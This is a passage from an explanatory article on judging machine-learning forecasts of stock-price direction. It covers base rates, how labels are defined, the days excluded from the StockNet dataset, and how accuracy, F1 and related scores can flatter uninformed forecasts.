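# Judging machine-learning forecasts of stock direction: class imbalance, directional accuracy and the limits of F1 scores

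## What a direction forecast is and how it is scored

A stock-direction forecast predicts whether the price of a share, or of a share index such as the S&P 500, will be higher or lower at the end of a set period than at its start. It does not predict how far the price will move. Many such forecasts now come from machine learning, in which a program fits a statistical model to past data and then applies it to new data. People usually score these models with four general classification measures: accuracy, precision, recall and F1.

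A good score is a reason to act on a forecast only if the model has found a pattern that will recur. The same score can also come from a market that mostly rose or from a mistake in the test.

### Returns, horizons and labels

Prices themselves are awkward to compare, because a $1 rise means a lot for a $10 share and very little for a $500 one. Forecasters therefore start from the return, which is the change in price as a fraction of the starting price:

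return = (price at the end − price at the start) / price at the start

A share that goes from $50.00 to $50.60 has a return of 0.60/50, or 1.2%. Some datasets also count dividends, which add little to the return over a day but a good deal over ten years.

A forecast's horizon is the length of the period it covers, from a few seconds to a year or more. With a one-day horizon, a forecast made at Monday's close applies only to Tuesday's close. Nobody can score a forecast without a stated horizon, because most shares will trade above today's price at some point.

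Once the period is over, the forecaster labels the return "up" if it was above zero and "down" if it was zero or negative. This is the simplest rule, and a different cut-off changes the scores.

### Classifiers, thresholds and test data

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, here "up" days and "down" days. Its inputs might be the past week's returns, trading volume, interest rates or word counts from the news. Its output is usually a number between 0 and 1, which the forecaster reads as the probability that the label will be "up". Logistic regression, ensembles of decision trees and neural networks compute that number in very different ways, but their forecasts are all scored the same way.

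To turn a probability such as 0.53 into a forecast of direction, the forecaster picks a decision threshold, most often 0.5, and labels every probability above it "up" and the rest "down". The same model with a different threshold gives different forecasts, and so different scores.

The forecaster fits the model on training data, which are past days whose labels are already known, and scores it on test data, which are days not used in the fitting. A flexible model can reproduce its training labels almost perfectly by memorizing them, noise included, and still do no better than chance on new days. A high score on training data is therefore almost no evidence that the model can forecast. With prices, the test days should also come later than the training days. For example, a model fitted on 2015 to 2023 could be scored on 2024 and 2025.

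### Twenty days scored by hand

Suppose a classifier has produced a probability for each of 20 test days, and the threshold is 0.5. The figures below are invented.

| Day | Probability of "up" | Forecast | Actual return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | up | +0.4% | true positive |
| 2 | 0.53 | up | +0.7% | true positive |
| 3 | 0.47 | down | −0.3% | true negative |
| 4 | 0.58 | up | +0.2% | true positive |
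| 5 | 0.52 | up | −1.6% | false positive |
| 6 | 0.55 | up | +0.5% | true positive |
| 7 | 0.48 | down | +0.6% | false negative |
| 8 | 0.44 | down | −0.5% | true negative |
| 9 | 0.62 | up | +0.9% | true positive |
| 10 | 0.54 | up | −0.4% | false positive |
| 11 | 0.51 | up | +0.3% | true positive |
| 12 | 0.49 | down | +1.1% | false negative |
| 13 | 0.57 | up | +0.6% | true positive |
| 14 | 0.46 | down | −0.8% | true negative |
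| 15 | 0.59 | up | −2.1% | false positive |
| 16 | 0.53 | up | +0.2% | true positive |
| 17 | 0.45 | down | +0.3% | false negative |
| 18 | 0.55 | up | −0.7% | false positive |
| 19 | 0.61 | up | +0.5% | true positive |
| 20 | 0.48 | down | −0.2% | true negative |

"Positive" in the last column carries no praise. It marks the class that the scores are about, the positive class, which in this field is usually "up". A false positive is a day with an "up" forecast on which the price fell, and a false negative is a rise that the model missed. Counting the four kinds of result gives the confusion matrix:

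| | Price rose | Price fell |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast "up" | 9 true positives (TP) | 4 false positives (FP) |
| Forecast "down" | 3 false negatives (FN) | 4 true negatives (TN) |

Accuracy, or directional accuracy, is the share of all forecasts that had the direction right. The correct ones are the 9 true positives and the 4 true negatives, so accuracy is 13/20, or 65%. (Forecasting "up" every day, with no model at all, would have been right on 12 of the 20 days, or 60%.)

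Precision is the share of "up" forecasts that were correct, which here is TP/(TP + FP) = 9/13, or about 69%. It matters most to someone who buys on every "up" forecast, because the other 31% of those purchases come just before a fall.

Recall, TP/(TP + FN), is the share of days with a price rise that the model correctly predicted. Here it is 9/12, or 75%. Precision tends to fall as recall increases, because a forecaster who lowers the threshold for predicting a rise will catch more of the actual rises but usually also predict rises on more days when the price falls.

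F1 folds the two into one number by taking their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the 20 days, F1 is 18/(18 + 4 + 3) = 18/25, or 0.72. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of its two inputs than an ordinary average is. With a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%, the ordinary average is 0.55 but F1 is 0.18. A model therefore cannot get a high F1 by doing well on one and badly on the other.

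The measure comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems, where few documents are relevant and it matters little how many irrelevant ones the system correctly leaves out. The formula therefore omits true negatives, so when it is applied to stocks, correct "down" forecasts do not directly raise the score.

### Why forecast only the direction

A direction label treats a rise of 0.01% and a rise of 5% as the same event, although an investor's return depends on the size of the move. Forecasting direction is still reasonable because many trading decisions are also two-way, such as whether to buy or stay out, or whether to hold or sell. Labels also limit the influence of extreme days. Most daily returns are small and a few are very large, and a model fitted in the usual way, by minimising squared errors, gives a 5% day roughly a hundred times the weight of a 0.5% day. A few crashes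 and rebounds can then determine the fitted model, whereas with labels every day counts equally. Forecasters can account for size afterwards by betting more when the probability is further from 0.5, or by using a separate forecast of volatility (the typical size of moves in either direction). Volatility is much easier to predict than direction because turbulent days tend to come in clusters.

Scoring only the direction still loses information, as the 20 days show. An investor who held the share only on the 13 days with an "up" forecast would have had nine gains adding up to 4.3% and four losses adding up to 4.8%. That investor would have ended about 0.5% down before trading costs, even though the model was right on 65% of the 20 days. Most of the losses came on the 5th and the 15th, but the confusion matrix gives each of those days the same weight as the 10th, when the price fell by only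 0.4%.

### Who makes these forecasts, and what sellers claim for them

Investment funds that trade using models treat direction forecasts as one input among several, often forecasting hundreds of shares at once so that a small edge on each can add up. These funds seldom publish their scores, but many researchers in finance and computer science do. Price histories are cheap, the labels are easy to compute, and standard software calculates precision, recall and F1 with a single command.

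The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, describes two kinds of trading products that sellers promote to the public with claims about AI: "bots" that place trades automatically, and algorithms that send buy and sell signals to subscribers. In its warning to customers, it reports that sellers have claimed returns in the tens of thousands of percent and "win" rates of 100 percent.

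A win rate is normally the share of trades that made money. If a seller issues only buy signals and customers hold for the stated horizon, the win rate is roughly the precision of the "up" forecasts, and it excludes every day without a signal. If the threshold in the 20-day example is raised from 0.5 to 0.6, only two "up" forecasts remain, on days 9 and 19, and both were right. The seller could truthfully advertise a 100 percent win rate even though the model missed ten of the twelve rises.

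The CFTC tells customers that "AI technology can't predict the future". That is sound advice for someone looking at an advertisement, but it is too blunt as a statement about forecasting. A model can be right 53 times in 100 without foreseeing any particular crash, and whether one can do so reliably is an empirical question.

According to the *Complaint* (2026) that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed against Joel Sofia, an unregistered adviser in New Jersey, Sofia told a client that his own AI software "always captured the upside while completely eliminating the downside". In a confusion matrix, that would mean no false negatives and no false positives. The client's account held about $1.2 million in January 2021 and had lost about 89% of its value by November 2022, after some 2,100 options trades. The SEC alleges that Sofia did not use the software to place the trades.

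Sometimes there may be no forecast to score. The SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025) against Morocoin Tech and six other companies concerns WhatsApp investment clubs where a "professor" and an "assistant" sent out recommendations that they falsely attributed to AI-generated signals. Screenshots of winning trades appeared in the chats, with praise for the signals' accuracy. The SEC alleges that people running the scheme posted at least some of them, and that no trading ever took place on the platforms the clubs sent their members to. It puts the losses at $14 million or more. Even genuine screenshots of winning trades would have been poor evidence of accuracy, because they don't show how many signals failed.

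Such cases continue, and not all involve shell firms. In late October 2026 the SEC sued BG Wealth Sharing and DSJ Exchange, accusing them of raising over $130 million with promises of 60% a month and bogus AI trading signals (Romero, 2026, *SEC alleges fake hedge fund forged seals to steal $130M*). In March 2024 it charged Delphia, a working advisory firm in Toronto, over a false claim that its AI identified future winners early enough to buy before other investors (Fortune, 2024).

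India's securities regulator announced that, from May 4, 2026, a recognised agency would regularly verify the past performance of investment advisers, research services and algorithmic trading (SEBI, 2026). The credit-rating firm CARE Ratings would run the agency, with the National Stock Exchange as its data centre. Regulated firms may use the verified figures in their advertisements. This should make invented track records harder to pass off, though a genuine return can still come more from a rising market than from forecasting skill.

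## Setting the label: how horizon and cut-off decide the share of up moves

In the 20-day example, a constant "up" forecast would have scored 60% because the price rose in 60% of the test periods. This share, called the base rate, depends partly on the market and partly on two choices the forecaster makes before fitting any model: how long the horizon is and how large a move must be to count.

### Why rises outnumber falls

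Broad share indexes have gained over the long run, so their average return is above zero. The average daily return is tiny compared with the usual daily swing, so up days only slightly outnumber down days. Over a year, the average return is larger relative to the usual swing, so rises outnumber falls by more.

A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of m and a standard deviation of s a year, and that one period's return has no bearing on the next. The standard deviation is the usual measure of volatility. Over h years the mean builds up to m × h, but the standard deviation only reaches s × √h, because good and bad stretches partly cancel. The mean therefore sits m√h/s standard deviations above zero, and

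chance of a rise over h years = Φ(m√h / s)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. It is 50% at x = 0, 69% at x = 0.5 and 84% at x = 1.

We assume m = 8% and s = 16%, which are plausible values for a broad US index. The table's last column gives the share of periods since 1950 in which the S&P 500 rose, from Carson Group's *Time Is Your BFF When It Comes to Investing*.

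| Horizon | m√h/s | Chance of a rise by the formula | S&P 500 since 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.03 | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| One week | 0.07 | 52.8% | 56.6% |
| One month | 0.14 | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| One year | 0.50 | 69.1% | 71.4% |
| Five years | 1.12 | 86.8% | 80.8% |
| Ten years | 1.58 | 94.3% | 90.4% |

The pattern is right, but the numbers fit only loosely, and no choice of m and s would correct that. A 53% chance of a rise on a single day would require m/s of about 1.2, and the index would then rise in 88% of years. Actual daily returns cluster more tightly around zero than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, so a small upward drift moves more of them above zero.

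The formula fits annual returns better. The S&P 500, with dividends, gained in 66 of the 91 years from 1928 to 2018, or 73%, according to NYU Stern's *Annual Returns on Stock, T.Bonds and T.Bills*. The formula gives 72% for those returns, which have a mean of 11.4% and a standard deviation of 19.6%. A Wealth of Common Sense's *The Ups and the Downs of the Stock Market* (2026) reports gains in 73 of 99 years if 2026's gains hold.

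The figures for long horizons are less reliable. Only seven full, separate decades fit between 1950 and today, so the ten-year figure must come from overlapping stretches of the same history. In *Volatility Lessons*, Fama and French (2018) studied the market's premium, which is its return minus that of one-month Treasury bills. They found that the distribution of premiums shifts upward faster than it spreads out as the horizon lengthens, as in the formula, but that there is still a substantial chance of a negative premium over three or five years.

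Drift matters less for single shares because they are more volatile. With the same 8% mean and a volatility of 40%, the chance of a rise is 50.5% for a day, 52% for a month and 58% for a year.

### Predicting direction from volatility

The formula has a consequence that is easy to miss. If s changes over time and a forecaster can predict it, the chance of a rise changes predictably too, even if nobody can predict the mean return. Christoffersen and Diebold (2006), in *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics*, worked out this link. Volatility is clearly predictable, so they argue that the signs of returns should be as well, provided the expected return is not zero. (If m is zero, the formula gives 50% whatever the volatility.)

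If the mean return stays at 8% a year while volatility ranges from 10% in calm markets to 30% in turbulent ones, the chance that the index rises over the next month is 59% in the calm market and 53% in the turbulent one. For a single day, the chances are 52.0% and 50.7%, a gap too small to be of much use. For a year, they are 79% and 61%, but today's volatility is a poor guide to volatility over a whole year. Horizons of a few weeks to a few months therefore look the most promising.

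Investors may demand a higher expected return when markets are turbulent, and if m rose in proportion to s, the ratio would not change and the effect would vanish. Even if the effect persists, 59% and 53% are both above one half, so with a decision threshold of 0.5 the forecast is "up" in either market. As long as returns are normal with a positive mean, a model built on this effect alone gives the same forecasts as the always-up rule, which forecasts "up" for every period. An investor could use the probabilities to vary the size of a bet, but directional accuracy doesn't measure that benefit.

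Skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution, can push the chance of a rise below one half even when the mean return is positive. An asset that gains 1% in nine months out of ten and loses 8% in the tenth has a mean return of +0.1% a month and a base rate of 90%. One that loses 1% in nine months out of ten and gains 10% in the tenth has the same mean but a base rate of 10%. Real skewness is much milder. As a rough correction for short horizons, the chance of a rise falls by about 0.066 for each unit of positive skewness and increases by the same amount for each unit of negative skewness. A monthly skewness of −0.5 would lift the index's chance from 56% to about 59%, close to the published 60.4%. For a single share with a positive mean return, a volatility of 40% and a skewness of +0.5, the chance would drop from 52% to about 49%.

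A forecaster who can predict changes in skewness as well as volatility may therefore have grounds to say "down". Christoffersen, Diebold and colleagues (2006) tested this on developed equity markets in several countries in *Direction-of-Change Forecasts Based on Conditional Variance, Skewness and Kurtosis Dynamics*, adding kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme returns are. They report "some success". They judged the forecasts partly by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a rise, 0 for a fall), so the result supports better probabilities but does not by itself show higher directional accuracy.

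### Where to draw the line

The base rate depends on both the horizon and the label's definition. The next table applies several definitions to the same imaginary index, which has normally distributed returns with an annual mean of 8% and an annual volatility of 16%, equivalent to a daily standard deviation of about 1%. The definition in the last row applies to a group of shares instead of one index.

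| Label | Share "up" | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Any rise in a day against any fall | 51% | 49% down |
| Up more than 1% in a day against all other days | 17% | 83% not up |
| Three classes, "flat" within 0.5% of zero | 32% | 38% flat, 30% down |
| Days between −0.5% and +0.55% removed | 50% of remaining days | 40% of all days removed |
| First to reach +2% or −2%, no time limit | 53% | 47% down |
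| Above or below the day's median share | 50% | 50% below |

Labelling each day as a rise or a fall, however small the move, keeps every day in the data and suits a simple choice between holding a stock and not holding it. But many of the labels then depend on moves so small that they are little more than noise.

Requiring a minimum move removes that problem and makes the positive class rare. Naribole, in *Stock Return Classifier (Part III)*, counts a day as positive only if SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, gains at least 1%. About 14% of days qualify, so a model that never forecasts such a gain is right 86% of the time. The chance of a gain above 1% also depends on volatility. It is about 31% when the daily standard deviation is 2% and about 5% when it is 0.6%. Turbulent periods contain most of the big rises and most of the big falls, so a model can do well on this label by detecting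 turbulence without predicting direction. Naribole's three machine-learning models ranked a random positive day above a random other day about 71% of the time, which may mostly reflect skill at forecasting volatility. One could test this by counting how often the same models' positive forecasts precede a fall of 1% or more.

With three classes, small moves get their own label, and researchers must decide how wide to make the "flat" band. One option is to base it on trading costs. *Label Unbalance in High-frequency Trading* (2025), which covers Chinese futures, labels a one-minute return flat if it would not cover the fee, and about 80% of its examples end up flat. Another option is to base the band on volatility. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026), a test of language models on 20 US companies, scales its neutral band to each share's recent volatility with a multiplier of 0.5, using only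 prices from before the forecast window. If the band is half a standard deviation either side of zero, it should catch roughly 38% of normally distributed returns, for calm and volatile shares alike. *UQ-LOB* (2026), which studies very short-term price moves, uses a quarter of a standard deviation, which would catch about 20%.

Forecasters can also choose the cut-offs to make the classes equal. In one set of experiments, *StochLOB* (2026) splits the training returns into equal thirds and then keeps the same two cut-offs for all later data. The test data therefore don't influence the cut-offs, but the classes stay equal only while volatility stays the same. If volatility doubles in the test period, the flat class shrinks from 33% to about 17%. At long horizons, equal thirds can also put small gains in the "down" class. For the imaginary index over one year, the lower cut-off is a gain of about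 1.1%, so a 1% rise would count as "down".

The triple-barrier method, which Marcos López de Prado popularised in the 2018 book *Advances in Financial Machine Learning*, copies the way many traders close a position. It sets a profit target above the starting price, a loss limit below it and a deadline. The label depends on which of the three the price reaches first, so it takes account of the path. A share that drops 5% and recovers by Friday is "up" on a weekly label, but a trader with a 2% loss limit would have sold at a loss. The distances to the target and the loss limit determine the base rate. With no drift and no deadline, a price is equally likely to reach +2% or −2% first, but it reaches +2% before −1% only one time in three. In the second case, a model whose "up" forecasts are right 40% of the time could be good. The horizon also varies from case to case, and the forecaster needs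 prices from within each period as well as at its end.

Ranking removes the market's drift. The forecaster compares each share with the others over the same period and labels the top half "up", or the top fifth if only the strongest matter. A share that loses 1.2% on a day when the median share loses 2% counts as "up". With a split at the median, the base rate is 50% in every period, so a rising market can't inflate the score. Ranking suits a fund that buys the shares it ranks highly and bets against the rest. It's much less useful to someone deciding whether to own shares at all, since a perfect ranking can still lose money for anyone who only buys. The comparison should be with the median rather than an index, because a few very large winners can pull an index's return above that of most of its members.

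### The days that StockNet left out

Another approach is to remove days when a share's price barely moved, as one of the field's standard datasets does. *Stock Movement Prediction from Tweets and Historical Prices* (Xu and Cohen, 2018) introduced this dataset, now known as StockNet or ACL18, along with a model called StockNet. The dataset covers 88 large US-traded shares from January 2014 to January 2016. The task is to predict from tweets and past prices whether a share will close higher or lower than on the previous trading day.

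Xu and Cohen labelled a move above 0.55% as a rise and a move of −0.5% or lower as a fall. They removed everything in between, which was 38.72% of the cases. They say they chose the two cut-offs to balance the classes. Of the 26,614 cases left, 50.22% are rises and 49.78% are falls.

Excluding small moves was reasonable for a study of whether tweets help to identify price changes, because a move of 0.1% probably has little to do with Twitter. Removing such moves from the training data is a fair way to reduce noise, but removing them from the test data changes the question from "will this share rise?" to "given that this share is about to move by more than half a percent, which way will it go?" A live user has to make the forecast the evening before, without knowing which days will be quiet.

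The best version of StockNet was right on 58.23% of the test cases. If it did no better than a coin toss on the quiet days left out of the test, its accuracy over all days would be 0.6128 × 58.23% + 0.3872 × 50%, or about 55%. The true figure could be higher or lower, but it is probably nearer to 55% than to 58%.

Ma (2026), in *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, shows how much leaving out days with small price moves can affect results, using daily gold prices from Shanghai and image-recognition networks that read price charts. Ma measures performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between forecast and actual direction, which is zero when the two are unrelated. The average MCC was −0.002 with every day included, 0.082 without the days that moved less than 0.6%, and 0.092 with a cut-off of 0.8%. It fell to 0.030 at 1%, where fewer days remained and the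 results varied more. Ma filtered the data before splitting them, which changed both the training and test days, so the higher scores could reflect better learning, an easier test or both. Ma states that the filter is for offline comparison and can't be applied when making a forecast.

A live user can filter by the size of the predicted move. *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction* (2026) reports results this way for SPY. Its tree-based model got the direction of the close right on 58.45% of all days, and accuracy improved as the predicted move grew, but the sample shrank. Of 799 test days, 420 had a predicted move of at least 0.5%, 154 had one of at least 1%, and only 20 had one of 2% or more.

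Researchers still remove days with small price moves from their data. *Predicting Stock Movement with BERTweet and Transformers* (2025) keeps StockNet's cut-offs and discards the moves between them. *Assessing the Capabilities and Limitations of FinGPT Model in Financial NLP Applications* (2025) tests a financial language model on the StockNet dataset, which it calls widely adopted. In *Opening-Price Shortcut in Stock Prediction* (October 2026), Fang, Yang and Zhou excluded moves smaller than 0.3% from four datasets, including StockNet's. They say they applied the same filter to every model they compared. Yet they report accuracies of 58.23% for the StockNet model and 57.64% for HAN, an older news-reading model, and both figures are identical to those Xu and Cohen published in 2018 using wider cut-offs. The comparison may therefore mix scores from different sets of days.

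*Can News Predict the Market?* instead keeps quiet periods as a neutral class. So does *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark that sorts moves into bands from "strong down" to "strong up", with boundaries chosen to make the classes more even in size.

### What to record about a label

For the horizon, the record should give the two prices that the label compares and the time of the forecast, because the forecast may be made after the first price is set. Fang and colleagues define direction from the previous day's close to the current day's close, but their models use the current day's opening price. Part of the move has already happened by then, and someone who buys at the open does not earn that part of a rise. A simple network with access to the opening price was right on 73% of their StockNet test cases, and its forecast matched the direction of the opening move on 89%.

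A study should state the exact cut-off, how it labels ties, which data it used to choose the cut-off and whether returns include dividends. Dividends can change a label. In 2015 the S&P 500 returned 1.38% with dividends, according to NYU Stern, but the index itself ended the year slightly lower. Changing the cut-off from zero to the Treasury bill return would turn five of the 66 up years between 1928 and 2018 into down years.

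When a study excludes cases, readers need to know the rule, how many cases it removed from each part of the data, and whether a user could have applied it before the outcome was known. Before the outcome, a user could leave out shares with no recent tweets but not small moves, because the size of a move is known only afterwards.

A study should report class shares separately for the training, validation and test data (validation data are the days used to choose between models), because classes that are balanced overall can be imbalanced within each set. According to Crestmont Research's *Percentage Positive and Negative Days Across Various Periods* (2025), the S&P 500 rose on 53.7% of days from 1951 to 2024, but on 59.7% in 2019, 56.7% in 2021 and 43.0% in 2022. The always-up rule would have been almost 14 percentage points less accurate when tested on 2022 than when validated on 2021.

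Xu and Cohen give class shares only for their whole dataset, although the test set covers just the last three months of 2015. If rises and falls were equally common in the test set, an accuracy of 58.23% would require an MCC of at least 2 × 0.5823 − 1, or about 0.165, but the paper reports 0.081. Either the test months had a less even split of rises and falls than the full dataset, or the two scores do not come from a single confusion matrix. Reporting the shares of rises and falls in the test set would have settled the question.

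## Reading precision, recall and F1: what each rewards and what it hides

The ranking of two forecasts can depend entirely on the score, even when both are tested on the same labels and days. F1 works well for some labels, but for a plain up-or-down label it can rank a forecast with some skill below one with none.

### Why accuracy fails when "buy" days are rare

Under Naribole's label, a gain of at least 1%, about 14% of days are "buy" days, so a rule that never forecasts "buy" is about 86% accurate but useless. Over 1,000 days with 140 buy days, a hypothetical model forecasts "buy" 150 times and is right 60 times. It misses 80 buy days and correctly passes over 770 other days, so its accuracy is 83%. The useless rule therefore scores higher on accuracy, even though the model's "buy" forecasts are right 40% of the time and a day chosen at random is a buy day only 14% of the time.

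F1 for the "buy" class reverses the ranking. The model scores 120/(120 + 90 + 80), or 0.41. The never-buy rule has no true positives, so it scores zero.

Velarde, Weichert and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification*, make the same case with 100 positives among 1,000 examples. They worked on risk assessment for the telecoms company Vodafone, where the positives are the rare cases that may cost the business a lot. One hypothetical classifier finds 50 of the 100 positives and raises 50 false alarms. Another never raises an alarm. Both have an accuracy of 90%, but the first has an F1 of 0.50 and the second has an F1 of zero. A classifier that flags all 1,000 examples also does poorly, with an F1 of 0.18.

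### Where F1 comes from

Search engines face an extreme version of this problem. The University of Mannheim's *Evaluation in IR* (2020) teaches students that if 98% of documents are irrelevant to a query, an engine that retrieves nothing is 98% accurate. F1 began as a measure for search systems, which is why it omits true negatives.

Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, trace the measure to C. J. van Rijsbergen's 1979 book *Information Retrieval*. Van Rijsbergen wanted a single number for precision and recall that also let users state how much more they cared about recall. The general form is

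Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

and F1 is the case β = 1. With β = 2, a missed positive weighs four times as much as a false alarm, and with β = 0.5 it weighs a quarter as much. The name dates from a 1992 conference on extracting information from text, and seems to be an accident: someone took a different function called F in van Rijsbergen's book for this one.

From there F1 spread to classification in general. Christen and colleagues found that many papers give no reason for using it, or say only that others in the field use it. They consider it appropriate when only one class is of interest and the other is large, but not when both matter. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, goes further and calls it unsuitable in most contexts.

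Searching for rare "buy" days is fairly similar to searching for documents. Ordinary up-or-down forecasting is different because correct "down" forecasts are also useful. They keep investors out of a falling market, and short sellers rely on them to make a profit.

### What forecasts with no information score

Suppose a share b of periods are rises and a forecaster says "up" at random on a share q of them. The forecasts have nothing to do with the outcomes, so on average the cells of the confusion matrix, as shares of all periods, are

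TP = bq, FP = (1 − b)q, FN = b(1 − q), TN = (1 − b)(1 − q)

Precision is then bq/q, which is b, and recall is bq/b, which is q. Without any information, in other words, a forecaster can expect a precision equal to the base rate and can have any recall at all just by saying "up" more often. A recall of 90% means nothing until one knows how often the model forecasts a rise. Putting the cells into the formula for F1 gives

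F1 = 2bq / (b + q)

The always-up rule is the case q = 1, for which F1 = 2b/(1 + b).

| Base rate b | "Up" on 25% of periods | 50% | 75% | Always "up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 53% | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

F1 goes up from left to right in every row, so someone with no information gets the best F1 by always forecasting the positive class. This hardly matters for a rare class, because an F1 of 0.25 is obviously low. It matters a great deal for rises in a share index. When prices rise on 53% of days, forecasting "up" every day gets an F1 of 0.69, which may well impress a reader. The problem is worse at longer horizons. With the S&P 500's base rates of about 71% for a year and 90% for a decade, the always-up rule has an F1 of 0.83 and 0.95.

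The same arithmetic explains why a threshold tuned to maximise F1 tends to push a weak model towards forecasting "up" every day.

### A model that wins on accuracy and loses on F1

Take 1,000 test days, of which 530 were rises and 470 were falls. Model A, which is invented, forecasts "up" on 513 of them.

| | Model A | Always-up rule |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 297 | 530 |
| False positives | 216 | 470 |
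| False negatives | 233 | 0 |
| True negatives | 254 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 55.1% | 53.0% |
| Precision | 57.9% | 53.0% |
| Recall | 56.0% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Model A is right on 21 more days than the always-up rule, though a statistical test is needed to judge whether that difference could be luck. Model A's "up" forecasts are also more reliable, and it correctly identifies 254 falls while the rule identifies none. Yet its F1 is 0.12 lower. The published SPY benchmark described earlier has the same reversal with real data.

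Rearranging the formula shows how this happens:

1 − F1 = (FP + FN) / (actual rises + "up" forecasts)

The numerator is the number of errors, which is 449 for Model A and 470 for the always-up rule. The denominator is 530 + 513 = 1,043 for Model A and 530 + 1,000 = 1,530 for the rule, so the ratios are 0.43 and 0.31. The rule makes more errors but gets the better score, purely because it forecasts "up" more often. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, derives this relationship and calls the number of positive forecasts an "odd thing to reward".

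It is fairer to compare Model A's F1 with that of random forecasts that predict "up" equally often. With b = 0.53 and q = 0.513, random forecasts would average an F1 of 0.52, compared with Model A's 0.57. Precision and recall show a similar gain. Model A's precision is 57.9%, against a base rate of 53.0%, and its recall is 56.0%, against 51.3% for random forecasts. Readers can't make this comparison when a paper reports only F1, because it requires q.

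### Swapping the positive class

F1 can be calculated with either "up" or "down" as the positive class. With "down" as positive, Model A has 254 true positives, 233 false positives and 216 false negatives, which gives an F1 of 508/957, or 0.53. The always-up rule scores zero because it never forecasts a fall. An always-down rule scores 0.64, which beats Model A, just as the always-up rule does when "up" is positive.

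Switching which class counts as positive can change F1 more when the classes are uneven. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give a confusion matrix with 50 cases in one class and 950 in the other. F1 is 0.727 with the small class as positive and 0.984 with the large one, while accuracy is 97% either way.

Studies of stock direction don't always make the positive class clear. Quantpedia's *Is Machine Learning Better in Prediction of Direction or Value?* summarises research by Zhao, Cheng and Shang on the sign of stock returns in excess of the risk-free rate. Their random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, had an accuracy of 61.31% but an F-score of only 38.65%. If the F-score is an ordinary F1, these figures imply that true positives were about 12% of cases and true negatives about 49%. The positive class is probably "down", because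 if it were "up", at least 49% of the periods would have to be falls, and the S&P 500 falls less often than that even from one day to the next.

This reading would also explain a strangely low score in the summary. When the researchers trained a lasso model (a linear regression that drops weak predictors) to forecast the size of returns, its F-score was 1.45%. When they trained it to forecast direction, its F-score was 37.80%. A model that predicts a small positive return in nearly every period almost never forecasts a fall, so its F1 for falls would be close to zero. The higher score means the direction model does forecast falls. It doesn't establish how good those forecasts are, because if 40% of the periods were falls, predicting a fall every time would score 57%.

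### Macro, weighted and micro F1

One way to avoid choosing a positive class is to compute F1 for each class and average the scores. Macro F1 is the plain average, while weighted F1 weights each class by its share of the cases. Micro F1 instead applies the formula once, to the total true positives, false positives and false negatives across all classes.

Micro F1 equals accuracy when every case has exactly one label and one forecast. Each wrong forecast is a false positive for the class the model chose and a false negative for the correct class. Across all classes, Model A has 551 true positives, 449 false positives and 449 false negatives, so its micro F1 is (2 × 551)/(2 × 551 + 449 + 449) = 1,102/2,000, or 55.1%, the same as its accuracy of 551/1,000.

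| | F1 for "up" | F1 for "down" | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Always "up" | 0.69 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Always "down" | 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

Whatever the base rate, uninformed forecasts of two classes can't be expected to beat a macro F1 of 0.50, though a lucky one may do so on a short test. For random forecasts, macro F1 is the average of 2bq/(b + q) for rises and 2(1 − b)(1 − q)/(2 − b − q) for falls. This average is highest when q = b, where the two parts are b and 1 − b and average exactly 0.50, and a constant forecast scores much lower.

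With three classes, the choice of average matters more. In the Chinese futures data from the previous section, about 80% of one-minute returns are "flat". A constant forecast of "flat" would have a micro F1 of 0.80, a weighted F1 of 0.71 and a macro F1 of 0.30, so a paper that reports "F1 = 0.71" without naming the average may be describing a model that never forecasts a move. Baygin and colleagues show a similar spread for a classifier that distinguishes between three classes, the largest of which has 800 of 1,000 cases. Its micro F1 is 0.890 and its weighted F1 is 0.888, but its macro F1 is 0.707 because it does badly on the smallest class.

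Software settings can change an average too. The always-up rule makes no "down" forecasts, so its precision for "down" is 0/0. Baygin and colleagues found that scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, returns 0, 1 or "not a number" here, depending on one setting. The rule's macro precision could therefore be 26.5% (using 0) or 76.5% (using 1).

### Balanced accuracy and MCC

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of rises that the model forecast correctly and the share of falls that it forecast correctly. For Model A these are 297/530 (56.0%) and 254/470 (54.0%), which average 55.0%. The always-up rule gets 100% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Any forecast that ignores the data also scores 50% on average.

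Because balanced accuracy treats the two shares separately, it doesn't depend on how common rises are. This helps when comparing a model's results in different markets, but it also means that the score doesn't reflect precision. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that catches 80% of positives and correctly rejects 90% of negatives, for a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Its precision is 89% when half the cases are positive but only 0.8% when one in 1,000 is, although its balanced accuracy is the same in both cases. If the same classifier were applied to Naribole's label, where 14% of days are "buy" days, about 57% of its "buy" forecasts would be right.

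MCC uses all four cells:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

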